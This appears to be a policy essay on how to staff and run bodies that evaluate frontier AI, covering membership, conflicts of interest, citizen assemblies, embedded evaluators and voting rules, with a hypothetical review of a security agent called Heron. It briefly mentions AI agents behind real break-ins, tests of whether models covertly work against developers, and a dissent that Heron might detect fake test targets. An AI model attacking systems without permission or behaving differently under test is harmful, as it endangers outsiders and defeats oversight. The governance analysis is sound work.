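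Publication would be the easiest of the four to improve. A few months after each major release, OpenAI could state whether its safety committee had asked for a delay or new safeguards and whether the company had agreed. It could leave out any technical detail that would help an attacker. Anthropic's trustees could do much the same for major decisions they had advised the company on. Outsiders could then see whether the advice had been followed, though the statements would not prove that it was good.

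## Who should sit on the body, and who should choose them?

Google chose all eight members of its AI council, which lasted nine days amid complaints about who was on it. Whoever sets up an AGI evaluation body will face similar complaints, and will find them easier to answer if each seat has a stated purpose. There are three good reasons to give someone a seat: the person knows something the others don't, stands to gain or lose from the decision, or has the public's authority to make it.

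### Knowledge, stake and mandate

Suppose the body has to decide whether a company may test a model's hacking skills on the live internet. Choosing members for their knowledge, their stake or their mandate would produce three lists with few people in common. Seats based on knowledge would go to security researchers, people who understand how tests go wrong, and a lawyer who knows the computer-crime statutes. Seats based on a stake would go to the company, its competitors, and the volunteers and small businesses whose computers an agent might attack. Seats based on a mandate would go to elected politicians, their appointees or citizens chosen by lot.

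The reasons also lead to opposite rules about personal interests. If an expert owns shares in the company, the body should replace her with an equally good expert who doesn't. But nobody expects the software maintainers' representative to be neutral about attacks on maintainers, because he is there to represent their interests. People get confused when a body doesn't say whether a member is an expert or a representative. The UN's AI panel, for example, includes several company employees as individual experts, but governments may well regard them as representatives of their companies.

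*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments are more likely to accept a report if many of them help to write it, but that this slows the work and can dilute the findings. Governments must approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, and a full cycle takes five to seven years. An AI panel that started when ChatGPT came out and followed that schedule would not have reported yet. The paper therefore recommends both a slow report that involves the UN's member states closely and a yearly one led by independent scientists.

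### Ways to divide the seats

The UN panel's members serve in a personal capacity, so nobody may instruct them. This is the simplest arrangement and suits a body that only summarizes research, but it depends heavily on the members' character and excludes people without expert credentials.

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies wood and paper from responsibly managed forests, uses a formula to balance interests. According to FSC's *Governance*, its members, more than 1,000 people and organizations, belong to an economic, a social or an environmental chamber, each with a third of the vote. Each chamber splits its vote equally between the global North and South, and within each half, organizations hold 90% of the vote and individuals 10%. The organizations in one half of a chamber therefore share 15% of the total vote (1/3 × 1/2 × 90%), however many there are. If a hundred timber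 companies joined, they would dilute one another's votes but not those of the environmental groups.

Equal votes don't guarantee equal influence. If a rule can change only when all three chambers agree, each chamber has a veto, which is most useful to whoever likes the existing rules. *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*, from the campaign group Earthsight, accuses the wood industry of using its veto against the most important reforms, including at the 2022 assembly in Bali. Environmental members could presumably use the same veto against changes they dislike. *The Forest Stewardship Council in Chile* makes the deeper criticism that private certification perpetuates social inequality and ecological damage, problems that fairer voting inside the FSC might do little to fix.

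An AI body with chambers would also need a list of the interests that get a chamber, and whoever writes that list has a good chance of deciding who wins the body's votes. If developers, users and the affected public each had a chamber, industry would have a third of the vote. If businesses that build products on the developers' models had one too, industry would have half.

A lay majority is easier to define. Britain's fertility regulator must draw at least half of its members from outside medicine and the relevant science, and a similar rule would prevent AI engineers from being the only reviewers of one another's work. But such a rule wouldn't specify what background the lay members should have, so a minister could fill every lay seat with retired bankers.

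In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested putting different kinds of members in separate groups. They wrote it at Oxford before the UN had settled the panel's design. A council of 40 states, elected for three years, would have supplied the mandate. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would have drafted the yearly report, with help from four working groups of the same size. Companies and civil society would each have had an advisory council, which could comment on drafts and, if its members were unanimous, add a footnote to the report.

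The division helps readers tell an expert finding from a government's objection when the objection is in a footnote. But the states could also rewrite the experts' text with a two-thirds majority, so 27 governments could change a scientific finding. Morse and colleagues accept this in exchange for political support. The two-thirds rule would be a bad one for a body that has to decide whether a particular model is dangerous, especially if some of those governments hoped to buy the model.

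The proposal also describes the panel's work as technocratic rather than value-laden, but one working group would suggest risk thresholds, which involve value judgments, and there are no seats for ethicists or lawyers. The panel would also have needed at least 115 people, not counting the advisory councils, which is manageable for a yearly report but too many for a decision about a test next week.

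### Choosing, paying and removing members

An open call can find good people whom the organizers have never heard of, but it leaves the choice to whoever reads the applications. The UN had about 65 applicants for each seat, so its reviewers could have chosen many quite different panels. Nomination by a bar association or an academy of sciences takes the choice away from the government and the developers, though it probably favors people who get on well with the senior members of their profession.

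Co-option, where members choose their successors, protects a body from outside pressure. Anthropic's trust works this way, although its trustees consult the company. But members may choose people like themselves. A lottery avoids this but can't be relied on to select a security researcher. It makes sense to use different methods for different seats, with professional bodies nominating experts, affected groups electing their own representatives, and a lottery choosing members of the public.

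Morse and colleagues suggest renewable two-year terms for experts. Short terms keep the experts' knowledge current, but renewal gives them a reason to please whoever grants it. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve a single eight-year term, which removes that reason. Eight years is too long in AI, where a tester's knowledge might be out of date in three. A single four-year term would be a fair compromise, with a few seats changing each year. Removal should require a stated cause, such as hiding a financial interest or repeatedly missing meetings, and a minister or company that the member has annoyed shouldn't make the decision.

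Pay affects who can serve. Professors and retired executives can afford to sit on an unpaid committee, but a nurse or a self-employed programmer may not be able to. The body should therefore pay members for reading time as well as meetings. Developers could fund this through a compulsory fee, provided they can't withhold it after a decision they dislike.

Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with, because developers pay or have paid many of the people who understand frontier models. The Oxford proposal would bar from the main committee anyone who currently works in industry or government, or who earns significant consulting fees from either. Each working group could include up to three people with ties to industry or civil society. Former employees could serve on the committee, so a researcher could join a month after leaving OpenAI, perhaps with most of her savings still in its shares.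 The rule against "significant indirect ties" might cover the shares, but the proposal's explanation of the rule mentions only jobs and consulting.

The World Health Organization's cancer agency has a good way to use experts with conflicts of interest. When it assesses whether a substance causes cancer, it can bring them in as "invited specialists", who share what they know but don't take part in the evaluation. An AGI body could question a developer's engineers on the same terms and lose little, since they don't need a vote to explain how a model works.

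Experts who vote should sell their shares in AI developers and disclose any grants or free computing from them. They should also stay out of cases involving anyone who employed or funded them in the past two years, and wait two years after leaving the body before working for a developer. Some of the best evaluators would refuse these terms, but the body would probably do better with a slightly less eminent expert than with one who will next work for a developer under review.

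### Which ethicists and which lawyers?

The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) recommends that a UN agency for AGI include ethicists from the public and private sectors in its management. The report came out of an online consultation in which 229 people answered at least one question. Among participants, 51% rated a multi-stakeholder body, assisted by narrow AI systems, as highly effective, compared with 47% for a UN agency working with other UN organizations. The difference is too small to mean much, particularly since the participants weren't a random sample and 76% of those who stated their gender were men.

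The recommendation also doesn't specify what kind of ethicist to appoint. An expert on Kant's metaphysics and a specialist in hospital consent forms may both be ethicists, but neither is an obvious choice. An AGI body will mostly face questions about imposing risks on strangers (the ethics of risk), treating people fairly in tests (research ethics), concentrating power (political philosophy), and the moral status of AI systems (the philosophy of mind). Two well-chosen people could cover most of these fields.

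Among lawyers, the body most needs an expert in administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions, because developers will challenge decisions they dislike. It also needs someone who knows liability and computer crime law. Human rights and international law matter when a test or a release affects people abroad, but the body could pay for advice on these when a case requires it.

Representing different moral and legal traditions is harder. Confucian ethics, for example, emphasizes people's roles and relationships, and the southern African idea of ubuntu holds that a person exists through a community. Judges in common-law countries rely heavily on earlier cases, while those in civil-law countries such as France start from written codes. In parts of the world, religious law governs family matters. A small body couldn't reserve a seat for each tradition, and doing so would imply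 that one person can speak for all Muslims or all Confucians, even though they disagree among themselves.

A more modest rule would require the two ethicists to come from different traditions, and likewise the two lawyers. When a case depends on differences between traditions, the body could ask for written opinions from experts in other traditions. Whether an agent should report a user to the police, for example, may depend on what a society expects of its police.

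### One ethicist among engineers

A committee could appoint one ethicist and carry on as before, because someone who disagrees alone may give in to the majority. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched another in length. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch and sometimes gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the wrong answer about 37% of the time, but only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer.

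In 1969, Serge Moscovici and colleagues tested whether a minority could sway a majority by having two people in groups of six call blue slides green. When the pair did so every time, the other four members answered "green" about 8% of the time, compared with about 1% when the pair was inconsistent. In a later experiment, a single consistent dissenter had almost no effect. So a small minority can have some influence, but it has much more when two people consistently say the same thing.

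Juries are more like an evaluation body because they discuss real cases at length. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reconstructed the first votes of 225 American criminal juries for *The American Jury* (1966). The side with a majority on the first vote won about nine times out of ten. This doesn't prove that the minority gave in to pressure, since the majority may usually have had the better case.

A lone ethicist is in a weaker position than a lone statistician because it is harder for her to prove her point. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin found that one person with the right answer to a mathematical problem can often persuade a group, while the majority usually prevails on questions of judgment.

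Groups also tend to neglect what only one member knows. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of students choose between three imaginary candidates for student president. About four-fifths of the groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the information, but fewer than a quarter did when different members had different pieces of it. In later experiments, groups shared more of the information that only one member had if they knew who was the expert on what.

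None of these experiments involved AI evaluators, and a professor with a reputation may be harder to sway than a student judging the lengths of lines. Still, the results support appointing at least two ethicists and two lawyers, telling the other members what each one's expertise is, and hearing from them before the engineers agree on an answer.

### May experts decide for the public?

Even a well-chosen group of experts has no authority from the public. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a few executives and officials are making decisions about AI in private. She cites polls in which 57% of Americans want immediate federal regulation and 86% support independent safety standards even if they slow AI down. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, mentions a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government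 or industry to handle AI guardrails. That is a reason to have independent experts on the body, but people can trust experts' advice and still want to make the decisions themselves.

Organizations that represent affected people often aren't a good substitute for the public. The main evidence is *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) by MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that began at Harvard Law School. It spent a decade studying multi-stakeholder initiatives, in which companies and civil-society groups jointly set standards for products such as palm oil and clothing. It examined 40 of them, including the FSC, and concluded that they had failed to protect human rights or hold companies accountable.

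Almost all of the governing boards that published their membership included both companies and civil-society groups. Only 13% included people from the affected populations, such as farm workers or those living near a mine, and none gave them a majority. The civil-society groups had less money and staff than the companies. They also needed company votes for major reforms, because the boards decided by majority or consensus. Most initiatives did not require unannounced inspections, and almost a third had no complaints procedure. MSI Integrity found that the initiatives could achieve good results when companies really wanted to change, but could do little once companies no longer did. Axon's ethics board had a similar experience.

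Bennett Freeman, who helped to found or run four of these initiatives, replied in the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs* that it was too early to write them off. He said they were always meant to supplement governments that couldn't or wouldn't act, not replace them. He also admitted serious flaws, such as an initiative on workers' rights that had no trade unions on its board. ISEAL, whose members run sustainability standards, welcomed the research in its *Response to MSI Integrity report* but wanted it to distinguish more between initiatives. It pointed to more than 700 studies of the effects of such standards and similar schemes.

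That is a lot of studies, but we can't tell from the number how many found benefits for the people concerned. MSI Integrity reports that only 5 of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their effect on those people in the previous five years. Freeman and ISEAL have an interest in defending the initiatives, yet they agree with their critic that such bodies can't replace regulation. This is a reason to doubt that the AI companies' planned standards authority will be enough, since it would have no government oversight and hasn't promised civil society any seats.

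### Asking the public directly

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked a sample of Americans to write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that 1,002 adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The sample matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Moderators cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant proposals.

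The researchers didn't simply choose the most popular statements, because a large group could then have outvoted a small one every time. Software sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they voted, and gave each statement this score:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Each term is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with a statement. A statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.475, while one with 86% support in both scores about 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second would pass, even if the first group were so large that the first statement had more support overall.

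The public's list had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each list. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias across nine social categories and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

The researchers still made many of the choices. They wrote 21 statements to start the process, and set the cut-off so that the public's list would contain as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model couldn't do that. Today's agents can send emails, so a moderator would need a moral reason to remove that statement. Anthropic also decided what to do with the result. It later added a principle about disability rights from the exercise to Claude 3's rules, but didn't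 adopt the whole list.

Participants in that exercise voted without meeting one another. In a deliberative poll, people read balanced briefings, question experts and talk in small groups before giving their opinions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports on a November 2025 poll of 503 people in the United States and India. They favored using AI agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of using them for medical and financial tasks, but were open to it with safeguards, such as having the user approve the final action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms rather than guess.

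Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, helped organize the Stanford forum. Their executives praised it, but the announcement doesn't mention any promise to follow the results. *Big Tech-Driven Deliberative Projects*, by Malkin and Alnemr, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also commissioned deliberative projects. A company that commissions a project can ask participants how its AI agents should behave without asking whether it should build AGI.

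Public institutions can choose broader questions. According to the EPFL AI Center, Switzerland's statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses for a citizens' assembly on AI. The 40 participants made 20 proposals, which the center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes as centered on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. Because only 40 people took part from 7,000 addresses, they may have been unusually interested in politics or AI. About 150 randomly selected EU citizens have also given the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy, with AI as one of the topics. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the Commission will use them to inform its work, which is a weak commitment.

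Governments often do little with what the public tells them. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared public consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States and found that policymakers in all three countries were not really responding to people's concerns. An AGI body could avoid this by promising, before it consults the public, to publish what people say and explain any decision that departs from it.

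Some proposals would let citizens do more than advise. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, to decide how fast the technology develops. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a smaller plan for the United States. A council of 100 randomly selected people would serve for two years and choose three AI "constitutions", the documents that guide how a model behaves. Only models trained on one of these could win federal contracts, but the council could not ban anything.

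*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Frazier's proposal for random juries to oversee AGI, claims that random selection protects against capture by special interests. Random selection does make it hard to choose friendly members in advance. But jurors who know little about AI depend on whoever briefs them, and under this plan experts from government and industry would prepare the training materials. Stanford had a better arrangement, in which academics and civil-society groups checked its briefings for balance.

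*Can We Save Democracy?*, The Nation's review of Landemore's latest book, objects that her broader plan to replace elected politicians would be undemocratic. One reason to agree is that voters can't remove someone chosen by lottery. This matters less if an assembly only answers a few questions for an evaluation body and elected politicians can still change the law.

### A body of fifteen

The following membership is for a national body, set up by statute, that approves dangerous tests and advises on releases. A parliamentary committee would confirm or reject each nominee but could not substitute its own.

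| Seat | Why it exists | Who chooses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluator | Knows how a test's set-up can change its result | Academy of sciences | Has probably worked for a developer |
| Security researcher | Can judge whether a test environment is isolated | Academy of sciences | Belongs to a small field and may have friends under review |
| Safety engineer from aviation or nuclear power | Has experience with accidents and near misses | Academy of engineering | Is used to technology that changes slowly |
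| Ethicist of risk and research | Looks for people who bear a risk without agreeing to it | Philosophical associations | Has no record of correct answers that anyone could check |
| Political philosopher who also knows the philosophy of mind | Covers concentrated power and moral status | Philosophical associations | May have little to add in routine cases |
| Administrative lawyer | Helps decisions survive a legal challenge | Bar association | May be too cautious about procedure |
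| Liability and computer-crime lawyer from another legal tradition | Can say who may authorize a test and who would pay for harm | Law faculties | Has few precedents to go on |
| Developers' nominee | Knows what a restriction would cost | Developers, with one vote per company | Will argue for the industry |
| Nominee of software maintainers and website operators | Speaks for people whom a failed test could harm | Their associations | Most of these people belong to no association |
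| Nominee from abroad | Speaks for foreigners who share the risks | Foreign regulators, in turn | Can't represent the rest of the world |
| Five residents | Judge what is acceptable without a professional or financial interest | Lottery balanced by age, sex and region | Depend on others for technical information |

Seven members would be experts, three would be stakeholders' nominees and five would be residents, so no group would have a majority. The experts and the nominees would serve a single four-year term. The residents would serve a single two-year term, after a paid briefing of about three months like the one Frazier proposes. The developers' nominee would leave the room when the body discussed their own company.

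Five residents are too few to represent a country. If the body picked them at random, a group that makes up a fifth of the population would have about a one-in-three chance of being left out (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). With 40 people, the chance falls to about 1 in 7,500. The five can ask plain questions and object when the specialists take a moral assumption for granted, but they can't consent on the public's behalf. The body should consult a separate assembly of at least 100 people on questions such as how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one disaster.

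The developers' seat is debatable, because companies have often dominated multi-stakeholder bodies. But one vote in 15 can't block anything, and the other members would hear the industry's objections before they decided. Leaving out trade unions is harder to defend, because AGI could affect almost all workers. Some of the five residents will probably be employees, but they won't have a union's research staff or negotiating experience with companies. If a government expects the body to deal with jobs as well as safety, it should give the unions a seat, perhaps in place of the second philosopher.

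## How should ethical and legal judgments enter the decision?

A body can choose its ethicists and lawyers well and still make poor use of them. Their skill hardly matters if they see the test results after the developer has announced a launch date, or if their opinion ends up in an appendix. The body's procedure determines when they get the evidence, what they vote on and whether the result is binding.

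### Five design choices, three years on

In 2023 Schuett and colleagues divided the design of a company ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, its resources, and how it makes decisions, including whether those decisions bind the company. Most of their advice has held up, though they would probably put less weight on the moment of release now.

They called the deployment decision "a decisive moment" and suggested that a board could oversee releases, review risk management or protect whistleblowers. But a board that oversaw only releases would have had no reason to look at the agents behind the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins.

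They expected an external board to be more independent and an internal one to be better informed. Anthropic is now trying to get both by giving outsiders desks in its offices, so the trade-off is less strict than it looked. They based their warning that bad appointments can make a whole board fail partly on Google's council, and nothing since has contradicted it. They also wanted boards to choose their own later members, but that isn't enough to keep a board independent. Anthropic's trust chooses its own members, and the company still hired one of its trustees.

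They predicted that few companies would accept binding decisions. OpenAI's safety committee can reportedly halt a release, but two attorneys general wrote the committee into the agreements that let OpenAI restructure. A company that needs something from a regulator may accept limits it wouldn't adopt voluntarily.

The warning about resources has held up best. Schuett and colleagues wrote that a company could withhold information, delay it or bury it in long documents. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers investigated OpenAI. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, reports that they initially got two days on site and eventually six. Mother Jones' parent organization has sued OpenAI. The volume of material can also limit scrutiny, even if a company hides nothing. The researchers had so much to review that they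 left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they thought the agents had significantly worse judgment than people.

### Five ways to take part

Ethicists and lawyers could vote on a mixed panel, sit on their own committee, work inside the technical teams, write opinions that the developer has to answer, or have the power to block or appeal a decision.

| Arrangement | Speed | Independence | Access | Influence |
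|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting members of one mixed panel | Moderate, since everyone has to learn enough to vote | Depends on who appoints them | The same papers as the engineers | Real, but the others can outvote them |
| Separate ethics and law committee | Slow if it waits for the technical report | High | Mostly second-hand | Weak unless someone must respond |
| Reviewers embedded in technical teams | Fast | Hard to keep | The best of the five | Strong on the tests, weak on the final decision |
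| Written opinions under comply or explain | Moderate, with a deadline | High | Whatever the developer supplies | Depends on who reads the explanation |
| Veto or right of appeal | Slow when anyone uses it | High | Has to come from another arrangement | The strongest |

On a mixed panel, an ethicist can interrupt an engineer to ask what a number means, which is very valuable. The disadvantage is that every member votes on every question, so lawyers vote on cybersecurity and security researchers vote on the meaning of a statute.

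A separate committee avoids this and protects its members from pressure to agree with the engineers. But it usually starts from a finished technical report. A committee that received only the 29.2% figure for Astra's attacks might never learn that the testers had counted blocked attempts as attacks. Schuett and colleagues add that small groups decide faster but that extra committees create friction, so coordination between committees may take up the time saved by keeping each one small.

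Under a "comply or explain" rule, a developer must follow a recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing. British listed companies have worked under such a rule since the Cadbury report on corporate governance in 1992. The rule is flexible because a company with a good reason to differ can say so. But Sridhar Arcot and Valentina Bruno found in *In Letter but Not in Spirit* (2006) that many companies that departed from the code gave standard, uninformative explanations. An AGI body would therefore need the right to reject an explanation that doesn't address its argument. The developer would also have to publish its explanation before the release, because even a good one published later wouldn't help anyone harmed in the meantime.

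A veto makes more sense for lawyers than for ethicists. If a release is plainly illegal, the other members should not approve it. A moral veto would let one or two people's values override everybody else's, and the research on ethicists' judgment gives little support for that. A right of appeal would suit moral objections better. If any three members could send a decision back for a second vote or refer it to a minister, a moral objection would get a proper hearing, though it would cause some delay.

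### Evaluators with company badges

Companies began to try embedding outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of them "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

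Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to control what they publish, speak directly to the company's board, see what its senior risk staff see, have no other significant business with the company, and be protected from retaliation.

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on the same day. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which also admitted that there were no standards yet for access or reporting and no settled way to fund such work. The arrangement is very close to what the letter's signatories object to, because Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluations directly and already runs a joint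 business group with it, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out.

The arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is better. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that since October six METR staff have had Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with them. METR can't see legally privileged information, which is normal, so it can't read what Anthropic's lawyers think of a planned release. A legal expert on an evaluation body would have to form their own view from the facts.

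While these terms were being negotiated, both companies were reportedly seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is sensible for a security hole, which criminals could use, but less so for a finding about the company's behavior.

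On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six gets four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce gets six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI had to approve Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which requests OpenAI declined. But it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those results go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so the public would learn nothing from Transluce about the kind of use that led to the Medicare breach.

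Critics mostly complained about access to people. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and the choice of partners but argued that the pilots don't meet Altman's pledge. He seems to be right, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

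All of this work is technical. Apollo, for example, will test whether models could covertly work against their developers. The open letter's signatories include the philosopher Seth Lazar and the law professor Kevin Frazier, yet the conditions include "deep relevant technical expertise" and don't mention ethics or law. That seems like a missed opportunity, because an embedded ethicist could ask who a test might harm while the engineers can still change it. Stuart McLennan and colleagues made a similar proposal in *An embedded ethics approach for AI development* (2020).

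People who have lunch with a team every day can start to see its problems the way the team does. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, who have had this problem. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision and found its staff too deferential to the banks. An AGI body could reduce the risk by moving its embedded reviewers to a different company every year and having them report to the voting members but not vote.

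### Every reason passes and the release fails

Even with good information, the voting rule can decide the result. Suppose a nine-member body may allow a release only if the risk is acceptable and the release is lawful and fair. Three members think both conditions are met, three think only the first is, and three think only the second is. Under majority rule, the release is allowed if members vote on each condition separately, because each gets six votes, but it is blocked if they vote on the release as a whole, because only three members support it.

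| Members | Is the risk acceptable? | Is release lawful and fair? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three | Yes | No | No |
| Three | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 6 to 3 | Yes, 6 to 3 | No, 6 to 3 |

Each member is consistent, but the body as a whole accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had earlier described it in courts with several judges. Christian List and Philip Pettit then proved, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can guarantee that the group's judgments will be complete and consistent if it must work for any combination of consistent individual views, count all members equally, and settle every proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone.

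The problem gets worse as the list of conditions grows. If members vote on "lawful" and "fair" separately, three might object only to the risk, three only to the legality and three only to the fairness. Each condition would then pass 6 to 3, even though all nine members oppose the release. Whoever writes the list of conditions therefore has some control over the outcome, which is a good reason to settle the list before anyone has seen the evidence.

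If the body votes on the reasons and lets the outcome follow, it can publish a coherent explanation. The developer learns what it would have to fix, and later cases can follow the same reasoning. But in the example, the body would release a model that six of its nine members want to hold back. Voting on reasons also gives members a reason to misreport their views. The three who object only on grounds of law and fairness can see that they will lose that vote. If they also pretend to find the risk unacceptable, the risk condition fails 6 to 3 and they get the result they want.

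Voting only on the outcome respects the majority's wishes, and no member gains by misreporting their judgment. But if the body rejected a model, its developer would ask which condition it had failed, and the body might have to answer that, for each condition, a majority thought the model had passed. The developer could use that answer in a legal challenge.

The two methods also lead to different mistakes. Suppose each member judges each condition correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. A member will then approve a model that meets both conditions only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), because a mistake about either condition leads to a "no". A nine-member body will wrongly block such a model about 52% of the time if it votes on the outcome, compared with 19% if it votes on the reasons. If the model fails one condition, the body will wrongly approve it about 2% of the time when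 voting on the outcome and 9% when voting on the reasons.

Real members share information and prejudices, so their errors aren't independent and the exact figures are unreliable. Still, voting on the outcome appears to be the more cautious method when every condition has to hold. It suits a decision such as publishing a model's weights, where a missed danger may be far worse than a false alarm and nobody can undo the release. Voting on the reasons is better for a limited release that the developer could withdraw the next day.

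A higher threshold can prevent the worst result, in which the body releases a model against the wishes of most of its members. If each of the two conditions needs seven votes out of nine, at least five members must accept both (7 + 7 − 9 = 5). But any three members can then block a condition. The simplest compromise is to vote on each reason and then on the outcome, and to publish both results. If they conflict, the members at least know what they disagree about and may be able to change the terms of the release.

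### Thirty days with Heron

A hypothetical AI agent called Heron finds and repairs security holes, and its developer wants to sell it to businesses. A national body of 15 members, with the mix of experts, stakeholders and residents suggested earlier, has 30 days to review it. The developers' nominee works for the company and leaves the room, so 14 members vote. A decision needs eight votes, a majority of the full membership. If it needed only a majority of those present, and eight members were enough for a valid meeting, five people could approve a release.

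| Days | Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | The body sets the questions and lists the evidence it needs | The developer refers the model too late |
| 1–4 | Staff check the evidence and stop the clock if anything is missing | The developer withholds information |
| 5–15 | Testers repeat and extend the developer's tests | They run out of time or computing power |
| 16–19 | Technical, legal and ethical groups write separate findings | One group waits for another |
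| 20–25 | All members meet, question the developer and vote | Deadlock |
| 26–30 | The body publishes its decision, reasons and dissents | The deadline passes and silence counts as consent |

Months earlier, the body had set three questions for agents of this kind: how often they attack systems they have no permission to touch, whether the planned release would break any law, and whether the people who might be harmed would be treated fairly. For the first question, it also required testers to be 95% confident that the agent attacks in fewer than one task in 100. Nobody had any results yet, so nobody could choose a limit that Heron was sure to pass.

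The developer hands over its test results (including failed and abandoned tests), its record of incidents, and the names of staff who worked on safety. It also signs a list of everything it has withheld. The body's testers then run Heron 300 times and see no attacks. If the true attack rate were 1%, they would see no attacks in 300 runs only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so Heron just meets the limit.

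Each group writes its findings before reading the others', so that the engineers' conclusion doesn't become everyone's starting point. The lawyers find that Heron will scan any address a customer types in, although computer-crime law requires permission from whoever controls the system. The ethicists notice that the limit applies to each task, however many tasks Heron runs. If customers gave Heron 10,000 tasks a day, a rate just below 1% would still mean almost 100 attacks a day, mostly on people who had never heard of Heron. To be equally confident of a rate below one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 clean runs, which they can't finish in 11 days.

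At the joint session, the members find the risk acceptable by 10 votes to 4, the release lawful by 8 to 6 and fair by 9 to 5, but then reject the release by 10 to 4. This is the discursive dilemma again. The recorded reasons show which changes might help, and the developer agrees to make customers prove that they control a system before Heron touches it, to sell to only 200 businesses for the first three months, and to pay for any damage without waiting for a lawsuit. On these terms, the votes are 11 to 3 on risk, 13 to 1 on law and 11 to 3 on fairness, and the release passes 9 to 5.

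The body publishes the votes, the reasons and the dissents by day 30, leaving out details that would help an attacker. One dissenter, a security researcher, thinks Heron could detect that the test targets were fake. Publishing her dissent takes very little effort and lets anyone check after a year whether she was right. The body also lists in its decision what would reopen the case: a confirmed attack on an outsider, a substantial change to the model, a plan to sell it more widely, or proof that the developer's evidence was incomplete. It then doesn't have to argue about whether an incident is serious enough to reopen the case.

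A developer could most easily defeat this procedure by referring a model late. By the time Heron reaches the body, its developer may have used it internally for months and promised it to customers. Developers should therefore notify the body before they first use a model internally on systems connected to the internet. Embedded evaluators could confirm that they did so on time.

Withheld information is harder to detect. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can refuse to give Apollo information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. Any of these can be a good reason or an excuse. If the developer won't supply a result, even confidentially, the body could assume that it was unfavorable. This gives an honest developer a reason to find a safe way to share the result, but it doesn't help with results the body never learns about.

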